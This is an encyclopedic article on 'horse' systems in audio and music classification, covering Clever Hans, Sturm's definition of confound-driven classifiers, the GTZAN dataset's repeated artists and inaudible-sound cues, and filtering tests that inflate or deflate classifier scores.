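# Horse systems in audio, speech and music classification

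## Clever Hans and what makes an audio model a horse

In machine listening research, a "horse" is a system that appears to perform a task, such as recognising a song's genre, but gets its answers from properties of the recordings unrelated to the task. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but got its answers by watching its questioners. Bob Sturm, who studies how to evaluate music software, gave the word its technical sense in 2014. Researchers have found horses, or similar systems, among music classifiers, fake speech detectors, tests for COVID-19 from coughs or dementia from voices, and language models that accept audio.

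### How Pfungst tested the horse

Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, and answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. When someone asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, Hans tapped nine times and then ten. The horse also gave the date of a coming Friday, spelled words using a numbered table of letters, and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. Fraud seemed unlikely because von Osten took no fee and Hans answered other people when von Osten was away. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men watched for deliberate signals and found none.

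Later that year Oskar Pfungst, a co-worker of the psychologist Carl Stumpf, ran controlled experiments, which he describes in *Clever Hans* (1911). The simplest was to ask Hans questions to which nobody present knew the answer. Pfungst showed the horse number cards that no person could see. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could know the total. Pfungst alternated these trials with ones in which the questioner knew the answer, so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired or stubborn animal.

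Hans failed nearly all the trials in which the questioner did not know the answer, so he must have been getting cues from the people nearby. To find out which sense Hans was using, Pfungst tested sight first. He fitted the horse with large blinders and asked for a number while standing out of its view, then stepped into view and asked again.

| Test | Cue available | Cue missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reading number cards | 98% of 42 answers right | 8% of 49 |
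| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Tapping a number, with large blinders | 89% of 56 | 6% of 35 |

The blinders had to be large enough that Hans could not see around them. Von Osten at first agreed only to small ones, and in 39 of 108 trials with those, the observers could not tell whether Hans had looked around the edge. Hans answered correctly in 72% of these doubtful trials. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight, as von Osten did, would have concluded that Hans needed no visual signal.

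Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, questioners bent the head and trunk slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads very slightly upward without knowing it, and he stopped. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4, stayed bent until 14, and Hans tapped 14. Stooping to write a note was enough to start Hans tapping, even when no one had asked a question.

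Blocking Hans's view with blinders showed that he needed a visual cue, but only the deliberate movements showed that the cue was enough to produce his answers, whatever the question.

### Sturm's definition

Sturm (2014), in *A simple method to determine if a music information retrieval system is a "horse"*, applied the idea to music information retrieval, the field that builds tools for searching, sorting and describing recorded music. Sturm explained the term to colleagues in *On horses in MIR* (2014), quoting the paper's definition of a horse as a system "appearing capable of a remarkable human feat" but "actually working by using irrelevant characteristics (confounds)". A confound is a property that is irrelevant to the task but varies with a dataset's labels. For Hans, the confound was the questioner's posture, which changed just as the taps reached the right number.

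Whether a feature of the music is irrelevant depends on the stated task. In *The "Horse" Inside*, Sturm (2016) gives the example of tempo, to which regularly spaced note onsets are relevant and the choice of instruments is not. For a program meant to name the instruments, roughly the reverse is true. The same program can therefore be a horse for one task and a good solution for another. Sturm found that a system presented as recognising rhythm in ballroom music worked by estimating tempo, which made it a horse for that task but would not if the stated task were tempo estimation.

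Researchers have to define a system's task before they can tell whether the system is a horse. Otherwise, if they discover that it gets the right labels from tempo, they can claim that the task was always just to give the right labels. Sturm calls this the sharpshooter fallacy in *Revisiting Priorities*, because it moves the bullseye after the shot.

The definition also concerns how a system works, and a score, whether high or low, is a poor guide to that. In *The "Horse" Inside*, Sturm imagines a program that recognises the rhythm of a waltz but has to guess at everything else. If there are seven dance labels, the program gets every waltz right and, by guessing among the other six labels, one in six of each remaining dance. Its average success per label is (1 + 6 × 1/6) / 7 = 2/7, or just under 29%. A horse can easily score higher, so a researcher who ranks systems by score would discard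 the waltz program, even though it is the only one doing any part of the intended task.

A confound in the data makes a model a horse only if the model uses it. The model may well use it alongside something relevant, in which case being a horse is more a matter of degree than the word suggests. Sturm did not mean the term as an insult, and pointed out in *How music listening programmes can be easily fooled* (2015) that a horse may be good enough for its application.

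### What a model receives, and how researchers score it

A digital recording is a waveform, a list of numbers that track the air pressure at the microphone over time. Ten seconds at 22,050 samples per second make 220,500 numbers. A spectrum shows how much energy a stretch of sound has at each frequency. To make a spectrogram, a program cuts the recording into short windows, computes the spectrum of each, and places the spectra side by side. The result is a picture with time along one axis, frequency along the other, and energy shown as brightness.

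In many systems, especially older ones, engineers choose a small set of measurements, called hand-made features, and give the classifier only those instead of the spectrogram. The best known are mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), often about twenty numbers per window that summarise the broad shape of the spectrum on a frequency scale close to that of human hearing. Neural networks can instead develop their own features, called learned features, from the waveform or the spectrogram during training.

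The choice between hand-made and learned features matters for finding horses, because hand-made features limit which cues can reach the classifier. In one experiment in *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments*, Sturm and Flexer (2023) could rule out instrumentation as the cue because their features described patterns in time and carried almost no information about the sound of an instrument. A network with learned features isn't limited in this way and can pick up anything in its input, including things that no listener would notice.

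Sturm and Flexer took 698 excerpts of ballroom music with eight dance labels and randomly assigned 488 to training and 210 to testing. They compared each model's answers on the test excerpts with the dataset's own labels, called the ground truth. Accuracy is the share of answers that match. Even a program that ignored the audio and always gave the most common training label scored 16%.

F1 is less generous. For any one label, say "waltz", precision is the share of the program's "waltz" answers that are right, and recall is the share of the real waltzes that it finds. The two combine as

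F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and with several labels researchers often average the result over them. On that average the constant answer scored 3%. The best trained model in the experiment reached about 72% on both accuracy and F1.

Detectors, whether of fake speech or of disease, usually output a number, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a "yes". Two common scores do not depend on that choice:

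- AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random positive above a random negative. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.
- The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally frequent. Lower is better, and chance gives 50%.

Suppose three positives score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three negatives score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The positive scores higher in eight of the nine possible positive-negative pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. With the threshold at 0.45, the detector misses one of the three positives and raises a false alarm on one of the three negatives, so the EER is 33%.

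These figures of merit all compare outputs with labels, so they contain no information about which property of the sound produced the output.

### Why more test questions do not help

Suppose researchers want to build a detector for singing in music excerpts. They have 1,000 excerpts, half with singing and half without, and by accident every singing excerpt is loud and every other excerpt is quiet. (Perhaps the songs come from commercial pop releases and the rest from one person's home recordings of solo guitar.) They train a model on 700 excerpts, and it learns a loudness threshold that separates the two groups and labels anything louder as "singing". It classifies the remaining 300 excerpts, 150 of each kind, without error, so accuracy and F1 are 100%, the AUC is 1 and the EER is 0.

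Rule V labels an excerpt "singing" when it contains a voice, and rule L does so when the excerpt is loud. The two rules agree on every excerpt from this source, so they get the same score on any test set drawn from it, whatever its size. The training labels don't distinguish them either, since both rules fit those labels perfectly. L is also much easier to learn.

The standard evaluation design nearly guarantees this outcome. Evaluations of this kind commonly assume that training and test data come from the same distribution, as Gouyon, Sturm and colleagues note in *On Evaluation Validity in Music Autotagging* (2014). A random split is a good way to meet that assumption, but it also carries the confound into the test set unchanged.

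Statistical tests do not fix the experiment. The probability of getting 300 two-way guesses right is 2⁻³⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹, which rules out luck but not loudness as the explanation for the score. In *The "Horse" Inside*, Sturm traces the mistake of relying on such tests to the assumption that a high score can only come from luck or musical intelligence. Cross-validation, which repeats the training and testing with different excerpts held out, would give a perfect score each time. More data of the same kind would not help either, a point Sturm makes in *Revisiting Priorities* by imagining the ballroom dataset with a billion recordings.

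Pfungst was in the same position. If questioners who knew the answers had asked Hans another thousand sums, Hans would have answered about nine hundred correctly. As Sturm and Flexer put it, Pfungst instead kept the questions and changed how people posed them.

Changing the volume tests the singing detector in the same way. If the researchers set all 300 test excerpts to the same loudness, the model gives the same answer for every excerpt and its accuracy drops to 50%, though any listener can still hear which excerpts have a singer. If they make the excerpts with singing quiet and the others loud, accuracy drops to zero. An intervention is a deliberate change like this, made to see which cue the score depends on. This one is also an irrelevant transformation, because it should not alter the correct answer.

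### Horses and systems that generalise badly

A system can do badly on new recordings without being a horse. Suppose the singing detector did respond to the voice but was trained only on opera. It would probably miss a lot of rap because its training examples were too narrow, even though the cue it used was relevant. Lagrange and Rossignol call such a system a "Potemkin village", after the sham house fronts that Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great. Their example is urban sound scene recognition.

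In 2007 Aucouturier, Defreville and Pachet reported 96% on that task with a simple method called "bag of frames". It pools the MFCCs from all the windows of a recording, discards their order, and compares recordings by the statistical distribution of the values. The result was influential and made the problem look more or less solved. *The bag-of-frames approach* (Lagrange, Lafay and colleagues, 2014) reran the method on the original data and on newer collections. The main score was the share of a recording's five closest matches that came from the same type of place.

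The original data consisted of 16 recordings of avenues, streets, markets and parks in Paris, cut into 78 three-minute pieces. On those pieces the method again did about as well as in 2007. When Lagrange and colleagues kept each recording whole, the score fell to 71%. On two more varied collections, one from six French train stations and one from all over London, it averaged 48%, where chance would give around 30%. Simply averaging the MFCCs over time did just as well as the full method. (The newer collections have six and ten types of place against four in the original, so some of the fall from 71% to 48% may come from a harder task.)

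On the whole, the 2007 system was not a horse, because the broad spectrum of traffic or of a market crowd is surely relevant to the kind of place recorded. But its data covered so few places that it never had to handle two very different parks.

The fall from 96% to 71% is harder to excuse. Two pieces of one recording share the day, the microphone and the background, so a method can match them by those features without capturing what markets in general sound like. Lagrange and colleagues compare this to early genre datasets, in which several songs in a category often came from the same artist or album. The identity of the recording is a confound, and the system was a horse to the extent that the 96% depended on it.

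The distinction between the two faults is not sharp, but it is useful because they have different remedies. The detector trained only on opera would improve with more varied singing. Adding more loud songs would not fix the loudness detector, which needs loud recordings without singing and quiet recordings with it, such as guitar solos and lullabies.

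## Genre recognition on the GTZAN dataset: repeated songs, shared artists and sound below hearing

GTZAN is a dataset of 1,000 music excerpts that researchers have used since 2002 to test programs that recognise genre. Each excerpt lasts 30 seconds, and each of the ten labels has 100 excerpts: blues, classical, country, disco, hip hop, jazz, metal, pop, reggae and rock. George Tzanetakis and Perry Cook introduced the dataset along with a program that got 61% of the labels right. They deliberately included recordings of varying sound quality and kept no list of songs or artists.

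GTZAN was one of the first public datasets in music information retrieval, and it became the standard test for genre recognition, though no one designed it for that role. In *The GTZAN dataset*, Sturm (2013) counted 100 published works that used it, 96 of which evaluated programs by comparing their output with the dataset's labels. About half used no other dataset. Apart from Sturm's own papers, only five showed any sign that someone had listened to the excerpts. One of those five reported the impression that "no artist appears twice", but nine artists account for all 100 blues excerpts.

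### What Sturm found in the recordings

Sturm had no list to work from and so ran the excerpts through an audio fingerprinting service, which matches a recording against a database of known songs. The service identified 606 excerpts, and Sturm identified another 313 by hand. The dataset contains between 248 and 329 artists, depending on who plays on the remaining 81 excerpts.

Sturm also listened to every excerpt and catalogued the faults. The counts below come from the revised audit, published a year later in *The State of the Art Ten Years After* (Sturm, 2014).

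| Fault | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same passage of the same recording | 50 | Thirteen pairs of Coleman Hawkins excerpts in jazz |
| Another passage of the same recording | 21 | Two parts of Vince Gill's "Never Knew Lonely" in country |
| Another version of the same song | 13 | Metallica's "Enter Sandman" and a parody of it in metal |
| Possible wrong label | 52 | A zydeco song in country |
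| Distorted or damaged audio | 15 | A reggae excerpt whose last 25 seconds are useless |

Artists repeat in every genre. Bob Marley performs 35 of the 100 reggae excerpts, while disco, the most varied genre, has at least 55 artists. One passage of Queen's "Tie Your Mother Down" appears under both rock and metal, so any program that gives identical audio the same label must get at least one of them wrong.

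The count of wrong labels is less certain than the others because genres have no agreed boundaries. Sturm used tags that listeners had attached to songs and artists on last.fm, and defined each GTZAN label by the tags common among its excerpts. An excerpt was suspect if its tags fitted another label at least as well as its own. The zydeco song, by Wayne Toups, got 16 votes for country and 150 for blues, which in GTZAN includes a lot of zydeco. An earlier version of the rule had flagged 93 excerpts instead of 52.

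Sturm estimates that a perfect genre recogniser would score about 94.8% if its answers differed from the dataset's labels on those 52 excerpts. A program that scores 97% may therefore be worse at recognising genre than one that scores 94%.

### How each fault helps a program score

When researchers split GTZAN at random into training and test data, many of the duplicated recordings end up with one copy in each. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a recording the label of the most similar training examples, then finds a perfect match and copies its label without needing any information about genre. A classifier that stores only an average for each genre gains much less from the duplicate. If both copies land in the test data, a single success or failure counts twice.

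Shared artists have a similar effect. A program trained on twenty Bob Marley excerpts can label the other fifteen by recognising the voice, the band or the sound of the recordings. This predicts labels well because most artists stick to one or two genres, but someone who knows reggae can recognise it from a singer they have never heard.

Wrong labels make it more useful for a program to recognise the artist. Twelve of the metal excerpts are by the New Bomb Turks, a punk band, and Sturm flagged three of these as possibly mislabelled. A program that recognises the band can label those three as metal and be scored correct, while one that recognises punk will probably be scored wrong.

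Fifteen damaged excerpts are too few to raise a score much on their own. The varied sound quality of the whole collection is a bigger worry, because noise from a particular recording or studio can identify the source.

### Scores with an artist filter

An artist filter is a rule that keeps recordings by the same artist from appearing in both training and test data. Pampalk, Flexer and Widmer introduced it in 2005 for research on music similarity. For GTZAN, Sturm built one by hand, dividing the excerpts into two halves of 500 with almost no artists in common. He put John Lee Hooker in one half and Robert Johnson in the other, and included some blues and some zydeco in both.

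Sturm trained five kinds of classifier on each half of GTZAN and tested them on the other, then did the same with ten random divisions. Three were simple classifiers that used MFCCs and a few other measurements. The other two, SRCAM and MAPsCAT, were among the best methods reported on GTZAN. Sturm then ran everything again without 67 repeats and two distorted excerpts, which made 220 trained systems in all. Sturm averaged accuracy over the ten genres so that each counted equally.

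Removing the repeats alone made little difference to most methods, though the nearest-neighbour classifier fell from 63% to just under 60%. The artist filter lowered every method's score, from 7 points for the simplest classifier to 25 for MAPsCAT. SRCAM lost 22 points, more than a quarter of its accuracy, when Sturm applied the filter and removed the repeats. Both SRCAM and MAPsCAT had scored 83% in earlier tests, but they scored below 56% with the artist filter.

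Some of this loss may be unrelated to horses. With the filter, a system trains on only four or five blues artists instead of up to nine, so it may fail on the rest because its training examples were too narrow. Both causes probably contributed to the 62-point fall in SRCAM's F1 for blues. Sturm's comparison cannot separate them, because the systems tested with the filter had also trained on different recordings.

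### Sound below 20 Hz

MAPsCAT used scattering features, which had produced some of the highest scores on GTZAN. Andén and Mallat developed these features in *Multiscale Scattering for Audio Classification* (2011) to recover detail that MFCCs lose, such as the sudden attack of a note.

The method first splits a recording into frequency bands and tracks the strength of each band over time, much as a spectrogram does. A second set of filters then measures how quickly each band's strength rises and falls, which can distinguish a steady organ note from a trembling one at the same pitch. The program can repeat the process for a third layer. In the version that Andén and Mallat later tested on GTZAN, the first layer gives 85 numbers for each short stretch of music, and the first two layers together give 747. Their best score was 91.4%.

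In *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems*, Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar (2016) first examined the design of the features to find out why the scores were so high. Twelve of the 85 first-layer bands are centred below 20 Hz, roughly the lower limit of human hearing. The researchers then changed three parts of the experiment in turn.

The first comparison was between two ways of splitting GTZAN into training and test sets. One split assigned excerpts at random, 75% for training and 25% for testing. The other removed 70 repeated or distorted excerpts and allowed no artist to appear in both sets, which left 640 excerpts for training and 290 for testing. With first-layer features, accuracy was 79% on the random split and 55% on the artist-filtered one.

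Next they replaced the classifier. Andén and Mallat had used a support vector machine, which draws boundaries through all the measurements at once and is hard to interpret. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each to one measurement, so it is easier to see which measurements matter. The researchers trained trees on only the twelve inaudible bands. On the random split, these trees got 60% of the labels right, compared with 10% expected by chance. Tzanetakis and Cook's original program, which could use the audible music, did about as well.

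With the artist filter, the same trees scored only 22%. So the inaudible sound seems to carry information mostly about an excerpt's artist or recording, and only a little about genre in general.

Finally, they returned to the support vector machines and removed most of the sound below 20 Hz from the test recordings, using a filter that weakened it by at least 30 decibels. They listened to the results and noticed no difference, but the systems did much worse:

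| Features | Random split | Artist filter | Random split, low sound removed | Artist filter, low sound removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mel spectrogram | 78% | 53% | 39% | 30% |
| First-layer scattering | 79% | 55% | 32% | 22% |
| First two layers | 88% | 66% | 51% | 44% |
| All three layers | 84% | 68% | 65% | 53% |

Removing the low sound lowered the scores further, so the artist filter alone had not dealt with the inaudible cue. The two changes also affected genres differently. With first-layer features, recall for classical music rose under the artist filter but fell when the researchers removed the low sound, and the reverse happened for country.

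The size of the drop is harder to interpret, partly because the filter probably also removed a little audible bass. A filter of this type that cuts 20 Hz by 30 decibels still cuts 40 Hz by about 3. The systems had also trained on unfiltered recordings, so filtering produced combinations of measurements that were absent from their training data. This can cause errors even when the removed sound carried little information about genre. The decision trees avoid both problems because they scored 60% using only the inaudible bands.

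### Testing the same system with and without a confound

Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Dixon (2019), in *Characterising Confounding Effects in Music Classification Experiments through Interventions*, proposed a procedure that avoids the main weakness of an ordinary artist filter. They train a system once and test it twice, with an ordinary test and a "regulated" one in which a suspected confound can no longer help. Any change in the score comes from the test, because the system and its training data are the same.

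Researchers can easily make a regulated test for inaudible sound by filtering the recordings. They cannot filter out the artist, so they have to choose test excerpts by artists who are not in the training set. This is difficult with GTZAN because some genres have so few artists. Blues has only nine, and a random draw of training excerpts will usually include almost all of them, leaving few or no excerpts for the test.

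The 2019 paper's solution is a method called regulated bootstrap resampling. For each genre, it works as follows:

1. Draw 100 training excerpts at random from the genre's 100, putting each one back after drawing it. Some come up more than once, so the training data contain about 63 different excerpts. The other 37 or so form the ordinary test.
2. Make a second test by removing every excerpt whose artist also appears in the training data.
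3. If fewer than ten excerpts remain, pick artists at random and set aside all their excerpts until there are at least ten. Draw the 100 training excerpts again from the rest, then repeat the check.

In simulations, blues needed the third step in 99.99% of draws and disco in about 0.1%. The researchers repeated the sampling 40 times and made a filtered copy of each test. Their filter was much steeper than the one from 2016, leaving sound above 20 Hz almost unchanged and cutting everything below 19 Hz by 60 decibels. With 12 sets of features and 8 learning algorithms, they trained 40 × 12 × 8 = 3,840 systems and ran each one on four tests: ordinary, artist-regulated, filtered, and both artist-regulated and filtered.

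The artist-regulated test lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on average. This was not just an effect of its smaller size, because random subsets of the ordinary test with the same number of excerpts showed no such drop. The loss was roughly proportional to the original score. If y is a system's accuracy on the ordinary test, its accuracy on the regulated one was about

0.712y + 0.034.

A system at 70% would thus drop to about 53%, and one at 30% to about 25%. Blues again lost the most, falling 19 points, more than half its average score. Narrow training cannot explain the difference between the two tests in the way it could in Sturm's experiment, because both tests used the same trained systems. But those systems could still be less accurate on an unfamiliar blues artist because they had trained on so few.

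Filtering out the inaudible sound lowered accuracy by 9.8 points on average. Systems with scattering features lost 41% to 57% of their scores, depending on the version, while those with other features, including MFCCs, lost at most 4%. Most of these other systems could not use the inaudible cue because their measurements barely registered it.

Filtering out sound below 20 Hz reduced the average score for jazz by 37%, but the score for hip hop by only 5.5%, the least of any genre. This suggests that the systems were not using very low sound as a legitimate clue to genre, because such a clue would be most plausible in hip hop, with its heavy bass. Sound below 20 Hz is unlikely to be part of what makes music jazz. The source of this inaudible sound is unknown.

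Filtering also lowered scores on the training recordings, by 28 points on average. The systems were apparently using inaudible sound, or the overall energy it contributes, to recognise recordings from their training data.

The fourth test shows whether the two cues overlap. If the artist and the inaudible sound helped a system independently, removing both should reduce its performance by the sum of the two separate losses. For systems with scattering features, the drop was usually smaller. Recordings by one artist probably share equipment and studios, and therefore low-frequency noise, which would also explain why the decision trees in the 2016 study did so badly on new artists.

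The procedure can only measure confounds that researchers already suspect. To get a wide range of scores, the 2019 study left the learning algorithms untuned, so its figures do not estimate how well the best systems would do. It also did not retrain any systems on filtered recordings, which would show how much they could learn about genre without the inaudible cue.

### Whether the rankings survive

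Some reviewers of Sturm's audit replied that all systems face the same faults, so their scores can still be compared. On this view, GTZAN might inflate every system's score, but the best system would still score highest.

Sturm's own experiment counts against this. On the random divisions, SRCAM came first and MAPsCAT second, both significantly ahead of the three simple classifiers. With the artist filter, SRCAM stayed first, but MAPsCAT was no longer significantly better than two of the simple classifiers, and the nearest-neighbour classifier fell to last place. Anyone who chose scattering features over MFCCs because of MAPsCAT's lead would have relied on an advantage that disappeared with new artists.

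The 2019 results are more favourable to the defence, at least for shared artists. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs that swap places is (1 − τ)/2.

| Compared with the ordinary test | Kendall's τ | Pairs that swap places |
|---|---|---|
| Artist-regulated | 0.91 | about 5% |
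| Inaudible sound removed | 0.52 | 24% |
| Both | 0.45 | about 28% |

The high agreement in the artist-regulated test partly reflects the choice of methods, which ranged from nearly useless to fairly good. A method that scores 15% is unlikely to overtake one that scores 60%, even when the test controls for artists. Published comparisons usually involve strong systems a few points apart, and their order can easily change if some rely on artist cues more than others.

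Inaudible sound can change how systems rank on GTZAN. With features from the first two scattering layers, naive Bayes, a simple algorithm, scored lower on the ordinary test than everything except a neural network that barely beat chance. When the researchers filtered the inaudible sound out of the recordings, naive Bayes scored highest. GTZAN rankings can probably distinguish a good method from a very poor one, but they are not reliable for choosing between leading systems, especially if those systems take in sound below 20 Hz.

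### GTZAN in 2025 and 2026

Sturm asked researchers to take GTZAN's contents into account but never asked them to abandon it, and they still use it. Zhang and Qu (2026), in *ResMamba*, reported 88.99% with a new neural network, against 88.64% for the best published method they compared it with. The 0.35-point gap is much smaller than the 1.58-point standard deviation across their five test folds, and smaller still than the effect of an artist filter in the earlier studies. *ResMamba* divided GTZAN by genre, without an artist filter, but for another dataset, FMA-Medium, it used the official split, which keeps artists separate.

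Other researchers use GTZAN to choose between ready-made audio features. In *Evaluating Pretrained General-Purpose Audio Representations for Music Genre Classification*, Rai and Bhattacharjee (2026) favoured a set called BYOL-A partly because it scored 81.5% on GTZAN. *Music Genre Classification* (2026), a study of Nepali music, describes its 84% on eight genres as competitive with the 80–90% typical of GTZAN. If those GTZAN scores depend heavily on repeated artists, they are a poor benchmark for a different collection.

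GTZAN is also used outside genre research. *Frequency-Aware Self-Supervised Music Representation Learning* (2026) uses it to test beat tracking, and *RAG-Audio* (2026) uses brain scans of people listening to its excerpts to reconstruct what they heard. The dataset's faults are known, too. *Beyond File-Level Splits* (2026), which concerns duplicates in collections of digital scores and performances, cites GTZAN as a case in which repeated recordings affected some classifiers more than others and artist filtering changed their rankings.

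GTZAN is now also one of many tests for large general-purpose audio models. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) gives 93.0% for one version of Alibaba's model, compared with 81.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 76.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio. In *MAEB* (2026), a benchmark of audio models, the older Qwen2-Audio reaches 93.1%. Both Qwen scores are close to the 94.8% that Sturm estimated for a perfect genre recogniser.

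An artist filter within GTZAN may not help much with models pretrained on huge collections of audio, because those collections may well include Bob Marley, or even the recordings in the test. To keep artists separate, researchers would need to know what was in the pretraining data too, or test the models on artists who released their first music after that training ended.

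## Genre and tagging systems tested by filtering the audio

Artist filters and tests for inaudible sound only help researchers who already suspect the right confound. A more general test is to apply an irrelevant transformation, like the change of volume that exposed the loudness detector, and see whether a system's answers change. Sturm and several colleagues developed this test between 2012 and 2014. They mostly adjusted the balance of frequencies in a song, as a listener does with the bass and treble controls on a stereo.

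### How to inflate and deflate a score

Gouyon and colleagues wrote the method out as a procedure and applied it to systems that detect singing:

1. Choose a change that is irrelevant to the task. For singing, they used filters that weaken a random selection of 96 frequency bands by up to 20 decibels. The same filters would be a bad choice for a system that labels recordings "lo-fi", because the frequency balance is part of what that label describes.
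2. Check that listeners give the same answers before and after the change, and that the changed recordings still resemble the training data statistically.
3. To deflate the score, apply a random filter to every test excerpt that the system labels correctly. If the system now gets an excerpt wrong, leave that filter on. Try a new filter on the rest, and repeat until the system does no better than chance.
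4. To inflate the score, do the same with the excerpts that the system labels wrongly, until it is almost perfect.

Each excerpt passes through at most one filter, and nobody retrains the system, so any ability it has to detect singing stays the same even as its score changes.

Ordinary robustness tests make recordings harder to classify, for instance by adding noise, so a lower score may just reflect the added difficulty. A higher score after filtering is harder to explain this way, since the filters do not make a singer any easier to hear. But the search picks filters using the correct answers, which limits what the final scores can show.

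### Two genre systems in 2012

The first of these studies, *Two Systems for Automatic Music Genre Recognition* (Sturm, 2012), was less systematic. Sturm rebuilt two leading methods and trained them on GTZAN. AdaBFFs, based on the method that scored highest in a 2005 genre recognition contest, takes a weighted vote among 2,500 tiny decision trees, each testing a single measurement of the sound. SRCAM, which also appeared in Sturm's audit of GTZAN, measures how quickly the energy in each frequency band pulses. It then approximates a new excerpt's measurements by combining those of a few training excerpts, and picks the genre whose excerpts give the closest match.

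Sturm ran cross-validation ten times, so each system classified every excerpt ten times after training on different data. AdaBFFs averaged 77.6% accuracy and SRCAM 82.0%. Sturm then looked at disco excerpts that a system had mislabelled the same way all ten times. There were ten of these for AdaBFFs and twelve for SRCAM.

Some of these errors were understandable. One excerpt has only Barbra Streisand and Donna Summer singing slowly over piano and strings, without the drums and bass line typical of disco. But AdaBFFs always labelled ABBA's "Dancing Queen" as rock, and SRCAM always labelled "Kung Fu Fighting" as hip hop and "Funkytown" as reggae. Both systems consistently labelled the Rolling Stones' "Honky Tonk Women" as disco.

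These mistakes are strange, but a system that used relevant cues to recognise disco crudely could make them too. For a more direct second test, Sturm took 30 seconds of "Big Balls in Cowtown", a Western swing song by Bob Wills and the Texas Playboys, which both systems labelled as country. He split the sound into 94 frequency bands, switched some of them off, and ran both systems on the result. By trying different combinations, he got AdaBFFs to give the excerpt each of the ten GTZAN labels and SRCAM to give it eight of them.

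Sturm argued that people can recognise these genres on AM or FM radio, so a system that recognises genre should also cope with changes in frequency balance. He judged by ear that the filtered versions had not changed enough for a person to make such mistakes. His judgement is easiest to accept for the labels that required switching off fewer than half of the bands: disco, pop, reggae and rock for AdaBFFs, and disco, jazz, pop and reggae for SRCAM. Sturm got similar results with songs by Megadeth and Bell Biv DeVoe and with a blues excerpt from GTZAN.

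### Asking people to recognise a system's idea of reggae

In the third test, Sturm had the systems choose music that they rated as highly typical of each genre. A program combined four random loops from a set of 1,198 and repeated them for 30 seconds. The loops came from GarageBand, Apple's music-making program, and included reggae drum patterns and country banjo parts. AdaBFFs accepted a combination as typical of a genre if it gave that genre a probability above 0.999. SRCAM accepted one if its confidence in the genre was at least 1.7 times its confidence in any other. About one combination in five passed.

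Sturm then asked people to choose among the ten GTZAN labels for 20 excerpts, one per genre from each system. To take part, they first had to label ten real GTZAN excerpts without a mistake, and twenty people passed. They averaged 1.85 correct answers out of 20 on the systems' excerpts, where random guessing would average 2. The best listener got four, and two listeners got none. If everyone had guessed at random, two or three people would have got at least four.

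The listeners often agreed about what they heard, so they were not simply guessing. SRCAM's reggae excerpt contained a loud banjo, and 90% of them called it country. AdaBFFs's rock excerpt had a prominent walking bass, and 70% called it jazz. The systems had chosen these excerpts based on something other than what the listeners heard.

The filtering test shows more about how the systems label actual reggae than random stacks of loops do, because it starts from real recordings. Sturm defended the loops against the objection that they are not real music. He compared testing a system on more real songs to asking a horse for more sums, when it would be more revealing to ask which sums make 5. This is a fair argument for using loops to find out what the systems accept as reggae. But a system could use relevant cues on ordinary songs and still be very overconfident about sounds unlike anything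 in its training data.

### From genre to singing

In 2014, Sturm turned this approach into a general test in the paper that gave "horse" its technical meaning. Sturm ran two experiments on three leading music systems and concluded that all three got excellent scores without using musical knowledge. In *The State of the Art Ten Years After*, Sturm writes that one of the methods used subtle filtering, as in 2012, to make a system give the same piece of music any genre label.

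Genre makes this hard to test because people disagree about the right answers. Gouyon and colleagues therefore turned to automatic tagging, in which a system describes a recording with words, and tested only whether systems could tell if someone is singing. They used the collections CAL500 (502 pieces), MagTag5k (2,349) and MSD24k (1,677). They corrected the labels by listening and put no artist in both the training and test data, so shared artists could not explain the scores.

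The three methods tested were SRCAM, SVMBFFs and VQMM. SVMBFFs averages MFCCs and similar measurements over a whole excerpt and draws a boundary between excerpts with and without singing. VQMM assigns each moment to one of 75 typical sounds and models which sounds tend to follow which. On a broader test with 97 tags, the three methods did at least as well overall as four published systems.

Gouyon and colleagues both raised and lowered every system's score. The table shows the range of F1 scores across the three collections, averaged over excerpts with and without singing.

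| Method | Before filtering | After inflation | After deflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVMBFFs | 70–86% | 89–100% | No better than chance |
| VQMM | about 75% | 95–98% | No better than chance |
| SRCAM | 76–86% | 97–99% | No better than chance |

Filtering could also determine which method ranked higher. For any two methods and any test set, some filters made the first perform significantly better than the second, and others did the reverse. This held in all 48 comparisons.

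Unlike Sturm in 2012, they formally tested whether the filters affected listeners. They played 16 original excerpts and 16 filtered versions to 152 people, and half of each set contained singing. The listeners answered correctly 98.1% of the time and did no worse on the filtered versions. Half of them heard the originals first and half heard the filtered versions first, to test whether hearing the same music twice had helped. The order made no significant difference.

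### Whether the search is just an adversarial attack

Around the same time, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes to an image too small for people to notice could make a neural network misclassify it. They found these altered images, called adversarial examples, for every correctly classified test image they tried, on several networks. If almost any classifier can be fooled like this, it may seem unfair to call a music system a horse because someone found a filter that fools it.

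Gouyon and colleagues accept that the two methods are similar. Szegedy's team, however, used optimisation to find the most damaging change, whereas the music researchers tried fairly ordinary random filters. Songs pass through different studio equipment, radios and loudspeakers, so a useful singing detector must cope with changes in frequency balance. In *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015) asked whether adversarial examples could show if deep networks model music better than systems with hand-made features do. Sturm and Flexer (2023), in *A Review of Validity and its Relationship to Music Information Research*, also argue that such attacks can reveal what a music system relies on.

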